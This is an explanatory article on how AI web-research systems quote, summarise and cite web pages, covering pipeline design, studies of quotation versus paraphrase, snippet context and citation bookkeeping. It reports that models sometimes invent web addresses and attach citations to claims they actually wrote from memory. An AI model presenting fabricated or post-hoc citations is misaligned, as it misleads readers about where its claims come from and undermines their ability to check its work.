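# Faithfulness to sources in AI web research: quoting pages, citing them and reporting disagreement

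## How a web-research system turns pages into a cited answer

A web-research system is a program that uses one or more large language models to search the web and write an answer to a question, with citations. Researchers usually call these programs deep research systems; Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its own Research. The answer can run from a paragraph to a long report, and numbers in the text point to the web pages cited for its statements. A reader who knows little about the subject cannot judge a statement directly, but can follow its number to the cited page and compare the two. How closely they match depends on how the system handled the page's text while producing the answer.

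Web-research systems have collected quotations as evidence since the end of 2021, when *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser with a few commands, including search, follow a link, scroll and quote. When the model issued the quote command, the program checked that the words were on the current page and stored them with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored quotations. The quotations were meant to help human raters, who could check a claim against a quotation far more easily than they could research it from scratch. At DeepMind, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that wrote a claim first and then a quotation to support it. The program could restrict the output so that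 the quotation had to match the source word for word. Human raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), from Google, offered a definition of "supported". It called a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement.

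### The stages, and why text has to shrink

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. GopherCite worked with about 4,000 tokens in 2022. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic, gives 200,000 for the system it describes, or perhaps 150,000 English words. A hundred web pages of 3,000 words each would fill that window twice, so the system has to discard most of the text before it writes the answer. Current systems do this in several stages, each passing on less text than it received.

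A model first plans the research by breaking the question into parts and deciding what to look for. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems and found that planning varies among them. AI-Q, from the chip-maker Nvidia, has a separate planner that drafts an outline, while in MS-Agent, from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, the model in charge writes the plan before searching.

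Next the system sends queries to a search engine and gets back a list of titles, addresses and short previews. A preview is seldom enough to answer from, so the system fetches the text of the promising pages and passes it to a page reader. The reader condenses each page by copying passages word for word (snippets), writing a summary in new words, or both. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a research agent, a separate browsing tool reads a page segment by segment, takes notes on whatever bears on the query, and stops when further segments look unnecessary. The main agent receives only these notes.

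Developers also limit how much of a page is processed. MS-Agent gives its page reader at most 50,000 characters of a page and passes on pages under 2,000 characters unabridged. TrajectoryKit, another of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, allows 200,000. A figure in the appendix of a long report can therefore be cut before any model processes it. AI-Q uses a commercial search service instead of a page reader of its own. The service returns text from the top three results and one generated answer that covers all three.

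The researcher works on one part of the question, combining the page reader's output from several pages into notes with citations. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an "aggregator" does this job by merging the extracts for a task into a mini-report. After this step, a single sentence can be based on several pages. The model in charge reviews the notes and can order more searches if it finds a gap.

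Finally, the writer produces the answer from the notes on all the parts. In MS-Agent, one model drafts the text chapter by chapter and another edits it. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, the writer also converts the source identifiers included with the notes into one bibliography. Papers use different names for these stages. Hirsch and colleagues call the page reader the searcher. They call the writer the orchestrator because the model that assembles the answer often also directs the other models.

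They compare the process to a game of telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they heard. The comparison fits because the model that writes the final sentence has often never had the web page in its context. Instead, it has notes on a summary of the page, and a citation. AI-Q reduces this problem slightly by attaching the raw snippets to the notes. Both the content and the citation can change at any handover, though mistakes are far more common at some stages than others.

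### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic built its system from agents, which it defines as language models that use tools in a loop. A lead agent analyses the question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts several subagents, each with its own task and context window. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these findings and either requests more research or stops. Each subagent therefore acts as both page reader and researcher, while the lead agent plans and writes.

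Because the subagents work in parallel, the system can read much more text than fits in one context window. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this the design's key benefit in the weblog entry *Anthropic*. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task, which splits easily into parallel parts, was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The 90.2% is an overall score, so it doesn't show how many sentences in the reports match the pages they cite.

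Anthropic has also published prompts for the three roles, and a wiki page titled *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* summarises them. The lead agent normally starts three subagents and should almost never start more than 20. Each subagent's budget grows with the difficulty of its task, up to about 15 tool calls, and the system terminates it past 20 calls or 100 sources. The subagent must fetch the full page behind a promising search result. It returns a condensed report that includes any reasons to doubt the sources, such as speculative wording, marketing language or a news aggregator in place of the original. The lead agent then writes the final report itself, with instructions to leave out every citation.

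A separate citation agent receives the finished report and the documents and marks where each source belongs. It is not allowed to change anything else. According to the prompt, the text will be compared with the original after the citations are removed, and it will be rejected if there is any difference, even in spacing.

This rule keeps the citation agent from rewording a sentence to suit a page. If no page supports a sentence, the agent can only leave it uncited. The rule also means that sentences are matched to pages after they are written. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, citations are meant to stay with the notes from stage to stage, so a citation records where the material came from if nothing has gone wrong. A citation from Anthropic's last stage records only that the agent matched the sentence to a page. In most cases that page is probably also the sentence's source,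 since the subagents wrote their findings from such pages, but the procedure does not establish this.

### Three invented pages and four questions

An invented example makes the possible failures easier to tell apart. A river floods a town, and someone asks a research system how many people left. The search turns up three pages, all as invented as the town:

- **Page A** is a newspaper article from day one. The reporter writes that about 1,200 people had left.
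- **Page B** is a council report from a month later. According to the council, 2,150 people received an order to leave and 1,640 did.
- **Page C** is a blog post whose author copied page A.

The page reader reduces each page to a line or two, the researcher lists the figures together in a note, and the writer turns them into a sentence with a citation. The result is a claim, meaning one statement that a person can check on its own against a source. Four questions about a claim are easy to confuse: whether the cited page exists, whether the page supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model relied on the page.

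The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited page exists. Language models sometimes generate plausible web addresses that the system never visited. Hirsch and colleagues filter these out by comparing every cited address with the log of pages the system retrieved.

A page supports a claim if a careful reader, relying only on that page, would accept that the claim is true according to it. The page need not contain the claim's words. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, an encyclopaedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. That is enough to support the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The claim must also be complete enough to check. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the surrounding text makes clear who "he" is and when he was that age. The same problem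 is less obvious in the flood figures. Page A supports "about 1,200 people had left on day one", but "about 1,200 people left" reads as a total for the whole flood, which the reporter could not have known. The definition also leaves open how confident the reader must be, so two careful people can disagree over a borderline case.

Judging whether a claim is true takes evidence from outside the cited page. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their assessment and treat source quality as something to measure separately. The separation matters in practice. When a tester asked WebGPT whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, the model answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted an unreliable web page in support. In a passage Willison quotes from Anthropic's post, human testers noticed a milder problem, which was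 that early agents kept choosing content farms (sites written to rank high in search results) over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs.

A model relied on a page if it wrote the claim because of the page, rather than adding the page afterwards to something it would have written anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with the capital of Germany. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved documents.) A model that learnt "Berlin" in training writes it down, then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and a reader who checks it will find no error. If the training data were out of date, though, the same habit would lead the model to give the old answer and cite a page that contradicts it. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that they did not try to guarantee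 that GopherCite's quotations were the reason for its claims. When a model writes the claim before the quotation, there is little reason to think the claim came from the quotation.

Reading the finished answer can't show whether the model relied on the pages it cites, so researchers change the input. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and runs the model again. If the old value comes back, it came from the model's memory. Training that rewards correct answers does not seem to have much effect on how often models answer from memory and then attach a page. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three agents trained this way with the models they started from, on four datasets. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no detectable change in this behavior, and in the twelfth the trained agent did it more often.

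For the flooded town, the four answers can come apart as follows. The table assumes that the council's figures are right.

| Claim and citation | Page exists | Page supports the claim | Claim is true | Model relied on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,640 people left", with a council address that the model made up | no | no | yes | no |
| "2,150 people left", citing page B | yes | no | no | yes |
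| "About 1,200 people had left on day one", citing page A, whose reporter had miscounted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same sentence, citing page A, with a sound count; the model took it from page C | yes | yes | yes | no |

A hurried check is most likely to miss the error in the claim about 2,150 people, because the page is real and the model did take the number from it. But 2,150 is the number of people ordered to leave, and some of them stayed, so the model relied on a page that doesn't support its claim. Because this can happen, *Cited but Unused* calls a citation "faithful" only if the model relied on the page and the page supports the claim.

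## Summarising a page by quoting it

The page reader is the first stage that can drop the words "ordered to leave". Researchers call a summary extractive if it consists only of snippets from the page, and abstractive if it restates the page in new words.

The main reason to quote snippets is that they are easier to check than paraphrases. A program can search a page for the copied words in a fraction of a second without understanding them, and a person can do the same with the browser's search box. To check a paraphrase, a person or another language model has to read the page and compare meanings, and language models make mistakes when they do this.

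Paraphrase can combine and condense information in ways that copying can't, though. Page B in the flood example says that 2,150 people were ordered to leave and 1,640 did. "About three quarters of them went" is a fair summary, but those words are nowhere on the page. A page reader restricted to snippets has to pass on both numbers and leave the division to a later stage. It also has to leave a later stage to summarise any argument that an author spreads over ten paragraphs.

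### What quoting costs the reader

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with human readers. They distinguished five forms of answer. One test question was whether two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, have directors from the same country. An extractive answer lists passages about the films and directors, as a search engine would. A quoted answer joins short quotations with as few other words as possible. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but has to keep all their information, so it includes the directors' dates of birth. Neither the quoted nor the paraphrased answer states that the countries are different. An entailed answer may drop details and draw conclusions that follow from the sources, so it answers that the countries are different because one director is Argentine and the other British.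 An abstractive answer may also add claims that have no citation.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from a set of source passages, making ten attempts at each, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive forms, so that all of them drew on the same material. For comparison, the researchers added answers from Google's Gemini and answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory, for which a Google tool later found citations. The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several pages, and medical questions. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers. None of them checked the same question in two forms, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check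 faster.

The percentages below are worked out from the paper's counts. They include sentences with no citation at all.

| Form of answer | Average length in words | Sentences that their citations do not fully support |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (source passages) | 236 | not counted |
| Quoted | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 24% |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added afterwards | 34 | 57% |

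Just rewording the quoted answers raised the time people needed to check a sentence by more than 40%. Sentences with citations added afterwards took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. The difference remained when the researchers counted only properly supported sentences, so bad citations don't explain it. A more likely reason is that someone checking a quotation only has to see whether the surrounding text changes its meaning, while someone checking a paraphrase also has to decide whether the rewording is fair. Errors were also easier to spot in quoted answers, where two thirds of the sentences that weren't fully supported had no citation. In the entailed answers, two thirds of such sentences had a citation that supported only part of the sentence.

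Readers nevertheless found the freer forms more useful. Worledge and colleagues put the gain from one end of the range to the other at about 200%, which is odd because that is the largest gain possible on their scale of 1 to 3, but the direction and the reasons are clear enough. Of the quoted answers that got less than full marks, 80% of the medical ones were too long, and 72% of those meant for a third-grader were in the wrong style. One of the latter, about the Episcopal Church, used the word "bicameral". Paraphrasing helped with style but not with length, and ratings for the medical and multi-page questions rose only once the model could leave things out and draw a conclusion. The annotators who rated usefulness often could not tell whether an answer was correct.

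Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources are already readable, such as when a lawyer searches case documents. For simplifying a medical record, they recommend text that paraphrases the record or follows logically from it, with an expert to check it. They also suggest quoting the important claims in an answer and writing the rest freely, as journalists do.

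The subjects were people reading finished answers, whereas the page reader writes for another model. This strengthens the case for snippets, because the researcher and writer models can work from choppy quotations without much difficulty and do the smoothing and arithmetic later. Snippets are still easier to check, provided the system keeps each one with the claim drawn from it.

### Mixing summary and quotation

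A page reader can also return a summary together with the passages behind it. Some evidence for this comes from a related task, book summarisation, in which models summarise parts of a book and then merge the summaries. Mistakes can build up during this process. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) compared several ways of bringing the original text back in when merging. In a manual analysis of book summaries, the most faithful ones came from Extract-Support, a variant that gives the model extracted passages as support for the summaries it is merging.

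Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from the software company LangChain, uses a mixture of this kind. A Chinese blog post, *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*, reproduces the prompts from a version whose default page reader was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The summarising prompt includes the raw text of a page and sets a target of 25 to 30 percent of the original length. The model should keep the main facts and statistics, the names, dates and places, the order of events, and quotations from credible people. Some kinds of page have separate instructions. A summary of a scientific article, for example, should cover its methods, results and conclusions. The model returns the summary in one field and up to five "key excerpts" in another.

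The prompt makes it difficult to check the excerpts word for word, though they look suited to such a check. It contains no instruction to copy exactly. The excerpts are also joined by commas into a single piece of text, and since quotations contain commas themselves, a program can't reliably identify where each excerpt ends. In the worked examples, the quoted words run straight into "said NASA Administrator John Doe" with no quotation marks.

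The prompt also leaves out the user's question, so the system could reuse the summary for a different question. But if the council's flood report is mostly about drainage, the summary will be too, and it may leave out the evacuation figures. A later prompt in the same agent requires the model to preserve relevant information verbatim, but by then the model can copy only from the page reader's output.

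### Checking that the words are on the page

A stricter page reader needs a few more steps, most of which an ordinary program can do without a language model:

1. Give the page reader the question along with the page, and ask for word-for-word passages that bear on it, each as a separate item. Let it return nothing if nothing is relevant.
2. Have the program attach the page's address, title and publication date to every passage. A model asked to copy an address can get it wrong, and the program already has it.
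3. Normalise the passage and the page text in the same way. Collapse runs of spaces and line breaks into one space, and turn curly quotation marks into straight ones. Leave letters, digits and words alone.
4. Search for the passage in the page text and, if it is there, store its position.
5. If it isn't there, tell the model so and ask again. After a fixed number of attempts, throw the passage out.

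Some companies' APIs now return quotations in a separate field, which handles part of this work. Hirsch and colleagues used a similar loop in their evaluation, where a model had to extract the passages behind a sentence. The program checked that each passage appeared word for word in the input, and a model then checked that the passages together supported the sentence. If either check failed, the extracting model was told what had gone wrong and tried again. They also compared claims with the text the system had originally fetched, instead of downloading the pages again. This is sensible for snippets too, because pages change and different downloaders can extract different text from the same page.

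The search in step 4 is necessary because models have been surprisingly poor at copying. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, asked models to extract evidence from long documents. Only 11% of the passages from GPT-4o-mini were exact copies, but in 96% of its passages, at least half the text matched a continuous stretch of the source. The model was therefore mostly copying, with some changes. A reader would hardly notice these changes, which can be harmless but can also reverse the meaning, as when a "not" is added or dropped.

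Larger models have since become very good at quoting word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models were given sections of clinical guidelines to answer from and told to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the matching test, compared with 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-4.1 mini gave a matching quotation for only 36% of its claims, partly because it often gave none. Developers tend to use small models to read pages because the task involves so much text, so the stage that most needs accurate copying may be handled by the model that is worst at it.

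Their test accepted three kinds of match: exact, normalised (ignoring differences in capital letters and symbols) and elided (with an ellipsis in the middle of the quotation). Elided quotations can mislead. If the council's sentence is "Of 2,150 people ordered to leave, 1,640 did", a program that allows ellipses would accept "2,150 people … leave" as a quotation, even though it suggests that all 2,150 left.

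### Why a genuine quotation can mislead

Even without an ellipsis, a passage can match the page exactly and still give the wrong idea of it. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) used 16 extractive systems to summarise each of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Two annotators compared every summary with its article, looking for five kinds of problem, and found at least one in 484 of the 1,600 summaries (30.3%).

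One of the articles is about rubbish on Mount Everest. It opens by reporting that most climbers who try to reach the top fail. The next sentence is "But they do leave their trash." The following paragraph begins "That's why" and reports that an Indian army team will climb the mountain to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. The article later mentions that more than 200 climbers have died attempting the peak. Three systems' summaries of this article contain four of the five problems between them. The table illustrates the fifth with an article about a steak-eating contest.

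| Problem | What goes wrong | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "he" now points to the wrong thing | "That's why" comes straight after the sentence about failed climbs, so the army seems to be going because climbers fail | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | The word points to nothing, or could point to several things | The summary opens with "That's why" and gives no reason | 15.4% |
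| Incorrect discourse | Two passages seem to have a connection that the article does not make | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word has lost the other half of its link | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression | Readers could think that football players and wrestlers had won the contest | 4.9% |

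A summary can have more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 30.3%. The last row depends most on opinion. Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted only the 79 summaries that both annotators called misleading, out of 149 that at least one of them did.

The most common problems behind the 30.3%, incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse, make a summary confusing rather than false, and a reader may or may not guess the right meaning. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary state something that the article doesn't, and together they affect at most 5% of the summaries. Earlier researchers had found that about 30% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same collection stated something that the article didn't, so copying was still much safer than paraphrasing, at least with the systems of the time.

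Those systems came out between 2004 and 2022, and none was a chat model that could follow an instruction such as "make sure each passage makes sense by itself". But one finding doesn't depend much on the technology. The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, where the author is still introducing everybody. The two with the most problems chose the sentences that overlapped most with a human-written summary. These often came from the middle of the article and were full of words like "he", "that" and "but". A page reader looking for the answer to a particular question also has to take passages from the middle.

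The evidence for newer systems is more scattered. Hirsch and colleagues asked a model whether the whole page supports each snippet taken from it, and found failures in 3.8% and 6.4% of snippets from two 2026 systems. That test probably misses most of the incomplete kinds, because a page does support a sentence that begins "That's why". In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, only three of 1,383 citations in quoted answers pointed to a source that supported no part of the sentence, and all three quotations were out of context. In one of them, GPT-4 answered a question about Indian constitutional law with "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The statement is true, but it comes from an exam question in which students have to decide which of two statements are correct, so it isn't a claim made on the page.

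The clinical test revealed a much larger problem: genuine quotations often didn't fully support the claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model judge whether the quotations supported every point of a claim, without seeing the rest of the guideline. Claude Opus 5 had matching quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3%. In most of the other cases, the quotation supported part of the claim. Support for the rest was usually in the guideline too. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So for nearly half its claims, the model had the supporting text but left some of it out of the quotation. Longer claims explain only part of this. The percentages may not carry over to a page reader, because these models wrote a claim and attached the quotation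 to it, while a page reader picks quotations before anyone has written a claim. But in both cases, a good score on the matching test is very little evidence that a quotation is sufficient.

In the flood example, the user wants to know how many people left. The page reader finds the council's sentence, "Of 2,150 people ordered to leave, 1,640 did", but returns only the snippet "2,150 people". The program finds those exact words on the page and accepts the snippet. The researcher gets the snippet, the address of the council report and a question about people leaving, and writes "2,150 people left". The correct number is 1,640, but every check so far has passed, and a user who clicks on the citation will find 2,150 on the council's page.

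Quoting page A can fail in the same way. Suppose the reporter wrote "By nightfall about 1,200 people had left". The snippet is a complete sentence and passes the test, but only the date at the top of the page shows which night it was. Without the date, the figure seems to contradict the council's 1,640, and the writer may report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Models are bad at noticing that a true passage doesn't fit the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave models accurate passages about a different person, time or place than the one in the question. On questions the models had answered correctly without any passage, they switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding a passage that did fit almost removed the effect. A model is even less likely to notice the mismatch if the snippet leaves out the date or place.

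### How much text the writer needs

Short snippets also cause problems when a model writes the report. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each source the writer saw and kept everything else the same. The writer was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks used the title and abstract of a recent research paper as the question. The system searched a fixed collection of 1,062 papers and wrote a short report with citations. In other runs, it received the papers that the original paper had cited, which Chaganti calls gold sources. A second model judged whether the cited source supported each claim.

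| Characters shown per source | Supported claims, retrieved sources | Supported claims, gold sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters, or roughly 65 to 130 English words. The model also wrote slightly more claims with 1,500 characters than with 400, so its score did not improve because it made fewer claims. A different judge agreed with the first on only about three quarters of the claims, but it found a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.61 on retrieved sources. Nobody compared either judge with human readers on these reports.

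A likely explanation is that 400 characters of a research paper cover the title and the start of the abstract, which give the paper's subject but often not its findings. The model writes a finding anyway, and the cited paper doesn't support it. Many sentences on web pages also give a topic without the result, and using one as a snippet could lead to the same mistake.

The experiment doesn't test snippets directly, however, because the text always came from the beginning of the document. A longer extract therefore also reached deeper into the paper, and Chaganti notes that the design can't separate the effects of length and depth. Four hundred well-chosen characters might do better than the first 1,500. In an earlier study of Chinese web search that Chaganti cites, replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse, apparently because the relevant text was harder to pick out.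 Both results could hold if some context around the right passage helps but a whole page of other material hurts. Even with the 1,500-character extracts, 42% of the claims lacked support. A stronger writing model would presumably start from a better score, and it may gain less from the extra text.

### How much context to keep

The quotation shown to the user can be shorter than the passage the writer works from. The quotations in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues averaged 14.5 words, which is short enough to check quickly but far too short to write from. Because the program has stored the position of each snippet, it can give the writer the surrounding paragraph and still show the user a single sentence. Nobody has tested the following rules as a set, but each addresses a failure described above.

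- Copy whole sentences. A number needs the words that specify what was counted, so "2,150 people" is never a snippet, and "Of 2,150 people ordered to leave, 1,640 did" is.
- If a sentence contains "he", "they", "that" or "then", and the snippet doesn't make clear what the word refers to, add the sentence before it. Do the same if it opens with "but", "also" or "that's why". A program can catch many of these cases. Zhang, Wan and Bansal built one that looks for such words, and its verdicts agreed with the human annotators far better than those of general-purpose checkers.
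- Keep the page's date with every snippet, and the place or group that a figure refers to, even if these are in a heading or three paragraphs up. Store them in separate fields so that the snippet itself remains an exact copy.
- Keep whatever shows that the author isn't asserting the statement, such as "critics claim", "if the dam fails" or the instructions of an exam question.
- Don't allow an ellipsis inside a sentence. Store passages from different parts of a page as separate snippets, so that no reader, human or machine, runs them together.
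- Give the writer something like 800 to 1,500 characters around each snippet, and more if the sentence that qualifies a figure is further away. The range comes from one small model reading research papers, so a developer should try several lengths on their own pages.
- Once there is a claim, compare it with the quotation alone. If the quotation covers only half of it, search the same page for the other half before discarding the claim. In the clinical test, that search more than doubled the share of Opus 5's claims with full support.

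## Citation numbers: assigning them and keeping them attached to the right page

A snippet with all its context is still no use to the reader if the number after the claim leads to a different page. Keeping each number with its page is record-keeping, and an ordinary program does most of it better than a language model.

The simplest citation is a number in brackets, which readers need the list of sources at the end of the answer to interpret. A link contains the page's address, so it still works if somebody copies the sentence into another document, but it leads to a whole page, which may be very long. Some companies' interfaces also return a structured record, separate from the prose, that can hold the source, the quoted text and its position. Readers usually see only a number or an icon, which the program makes from the record.

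### What the records contain

Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a detailed record of this kind for questions about documents that a developer supplies. The interface splits each document into sentences. Claude uses a compact internal notation to mark the sentences it cites, and the interface converts this into the document's number, a start and end position, and the text between them. Claude never retypes the quotation, so it can't make the copying errors described in the previous section.

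Citation positions in plain text are characters counted from 0, and in a PDF they are pages counted from 1. The end position is always just past the cited part, so a start page of 5 and an end page of 6 means page 5 alone. The developer can also supply a title and a "context" field, which Claude reads but can't cite. If the date of a newspaper article is stored only there, Claude can use it in the answer but can't cite it.

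According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each citation from Claude's web search includes the page's address and title, up to 150 characters of its text, and an encrypted index that the developer must send back unchanged if the conversation continues. The developer can't read the index, so can't use it to find the passage on the page. In the documentation's example, Claude writes that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted text gives his dates and the beginning of a list of his professions, but ends before any mention of a birthplace. The Wikipedia article it comes from may well name Petoskey further down, but a reader can't tell from the citation.

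OpenAI's interface gives the page's address and the position of the cited words in the answer. Google's Gemini maps segments of the answer to entries in a numbered list of sources. Both follow the general pattern that *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) describes for answers based on retrieved documents, where the response records which part of the answer each source supports. A position in the answer shows exactly which words a citation covers, but it doesn't locate the supporting passage on the page. The positions in Claude's document citations do locate the passage in the source.

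A valid position in a document proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. For example, the misleading snippet "2,150 people" would have a valid position. The interface may also return no citation. Anthropic warns developers who extract a list of values from a document that the interface doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for each item. If the prompt asks only for JSON, a common data format, the response may contain few citations or none.

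### How a number ends up on the wrong page

Suppose two researchers work on the flood in parallel. The first looks up how many people left, reads pages A and B, and numbers them 1 and 2. The second looks up what the council ordered, reads pages B and C, and also numbers them 1 and 2. The second researcher's notes include "The council ordered 2,150 people to leave (1)", where 1 means page B. If the writer combines the notes but keeps only the first researcher's list, this sentence will cite page A, a newspaper article from a month before the council's report. The link works and the page is about the right flood, so nobody will notice the mistake without reading the article.

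Later edits can also leave citation numbers pointing to the wrong pages. Suppose an editor deletes the only sentence that cites source 2, then removes that source from the list. Source 3 becomes source 2, and every 3 in the text has to change to a 2. A model that revises a long report chapter by chapter never has all of those citations in its context at once.

Citation records that store positions in the answer can also end up marking the wrong words. If the program cuts a 40-character opening phrase, every later citation covers words 40 characters too far along. Adding visible markers moves the text too, so the program should insert the last marker first and work backwards. Even without an edit, positions can be wrong if one program counts characters and another counts bytes. In UTF-8, "é" is one character but two bytes, so the error grows with each accented letter.

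Sometimes the writer works from an internal document, such as "notes from researcher 2", and cites it even though the reader cannot open it. A structured record does not prevent this. If a developer passes the researchers' notes to Claude as documents, the interface will return exact positions in the notes, not in the original pages.

Many human authors put a single citation at the end of a paragraph, and models do it too. For example, in "By the first nightfall about 1,200 people had left. The council had ordered 2,150 people to go, and 1,640 did (2)", source 2 is the council's report. It supports only the second sentence, but a reader could easily assume that it covers both. If an editor moves the second sentence, the first is left without a citation. A marker after every claim avoids both problems but adds some clutter, which the program can reduce by merging identical neighbouring markers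 when it displays the answer.

### A source registry

Most of these errors arise because a citation number identifies a page only within a particular list, and the system keeps several lists or changes the one it has. A source registry is a single list, kept by the program, that gives each fetched page one permanent identifier. The models work only with these identifiers, and the program assigns the numbers readers see at the end.

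1. When the system fetches a page, follow any redirects and strip tracking codes from the address. If the address is already in the registry, use its identifier. Otherwise assign a new one and store the address, title, date and fetched text under it. Never change or reuse an identifier.
2. Attach the identifier to every snippet before another model sees it.
3. Tell the researchers to cite identifiers only. If one of them returns its own numbered list anyway, look up each address and replace the numbers in its notes before merging them with anyone else's.
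4. Tell the writer to put an identifier after each claim. Reject any identifier that isn't in the registry, and any web address that the model typed itself.
5. After the last edit, go through the text from the beginning, number the sources in order of first appearance, and build the list of sources from the registry.
6. Keep the version with identifiers. Make any later change in that version and repeat step 5.

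Identifiers should not look like ordinary citation numbers. If they run P101, P102, P103, then a plain 1 in a researcher's note must come from a private list, and the program can stop and translate it. For the two researchers above, the translation looks like this:

| Researcher | Its own number | Page | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | A, newspaper | P101 |
| First | 2 | B, council | P102 |
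| Second | 1 | B, council | P102 |
| Second | 2 | C, blog | P103 |

The second researcher fetched the council's report again, but its address was already in the registry, so the report kept its identifier. The writer can now write "The council ordered 2,150 people to leave (P102), and 1,640 did (P102). By the first nightfall about 1,200 had left (P101)." In step 5 the council's report becomes source 1 and the newspaper source 2. The blog gets no number because the answer doesn't cite it. If an editor later moves the sentence about nightfall to the front, the program renumbers the sources, and the two numbers swap in both the text and the list.

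Some systems leave step 5 to the writer model, which adds a chance of error for no benefit. The registry also records only pages, not where a fact came from, which matters when sources disagree. The blog, for example, has its own identifier even though its author copied the newspaper.

Developers who run their own searches can combine a registry with Claude's structured records. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format in which the developer gives Claude each page with a title, blocks of text and a "source" field. The field accepts any stable text, such as P102, and the interface repeats it in every citation of that page. Each citation also has an index giving the page's position among all the search results in the request, across every message. That index would be a poor permanent identifier because it changes when the program drops an earlier result to save space.

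Claude can cite only whole blocks in this format. In one of the documentation's examples, a sentence about API keys comes with a quotation that also covers rate limits, because both were in the same block. Putting each sentence in its own block would make the quotation narrower.

### Addresses that models invent

Step 4 rejects any address that the model typed, because some of these addresses don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens. They tried to load every web address in ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy, which meant that the page had once existed, and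 as fabricated if it didn't.

Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't load, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% looked fabricated. Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Addresses | Did not load | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
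| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

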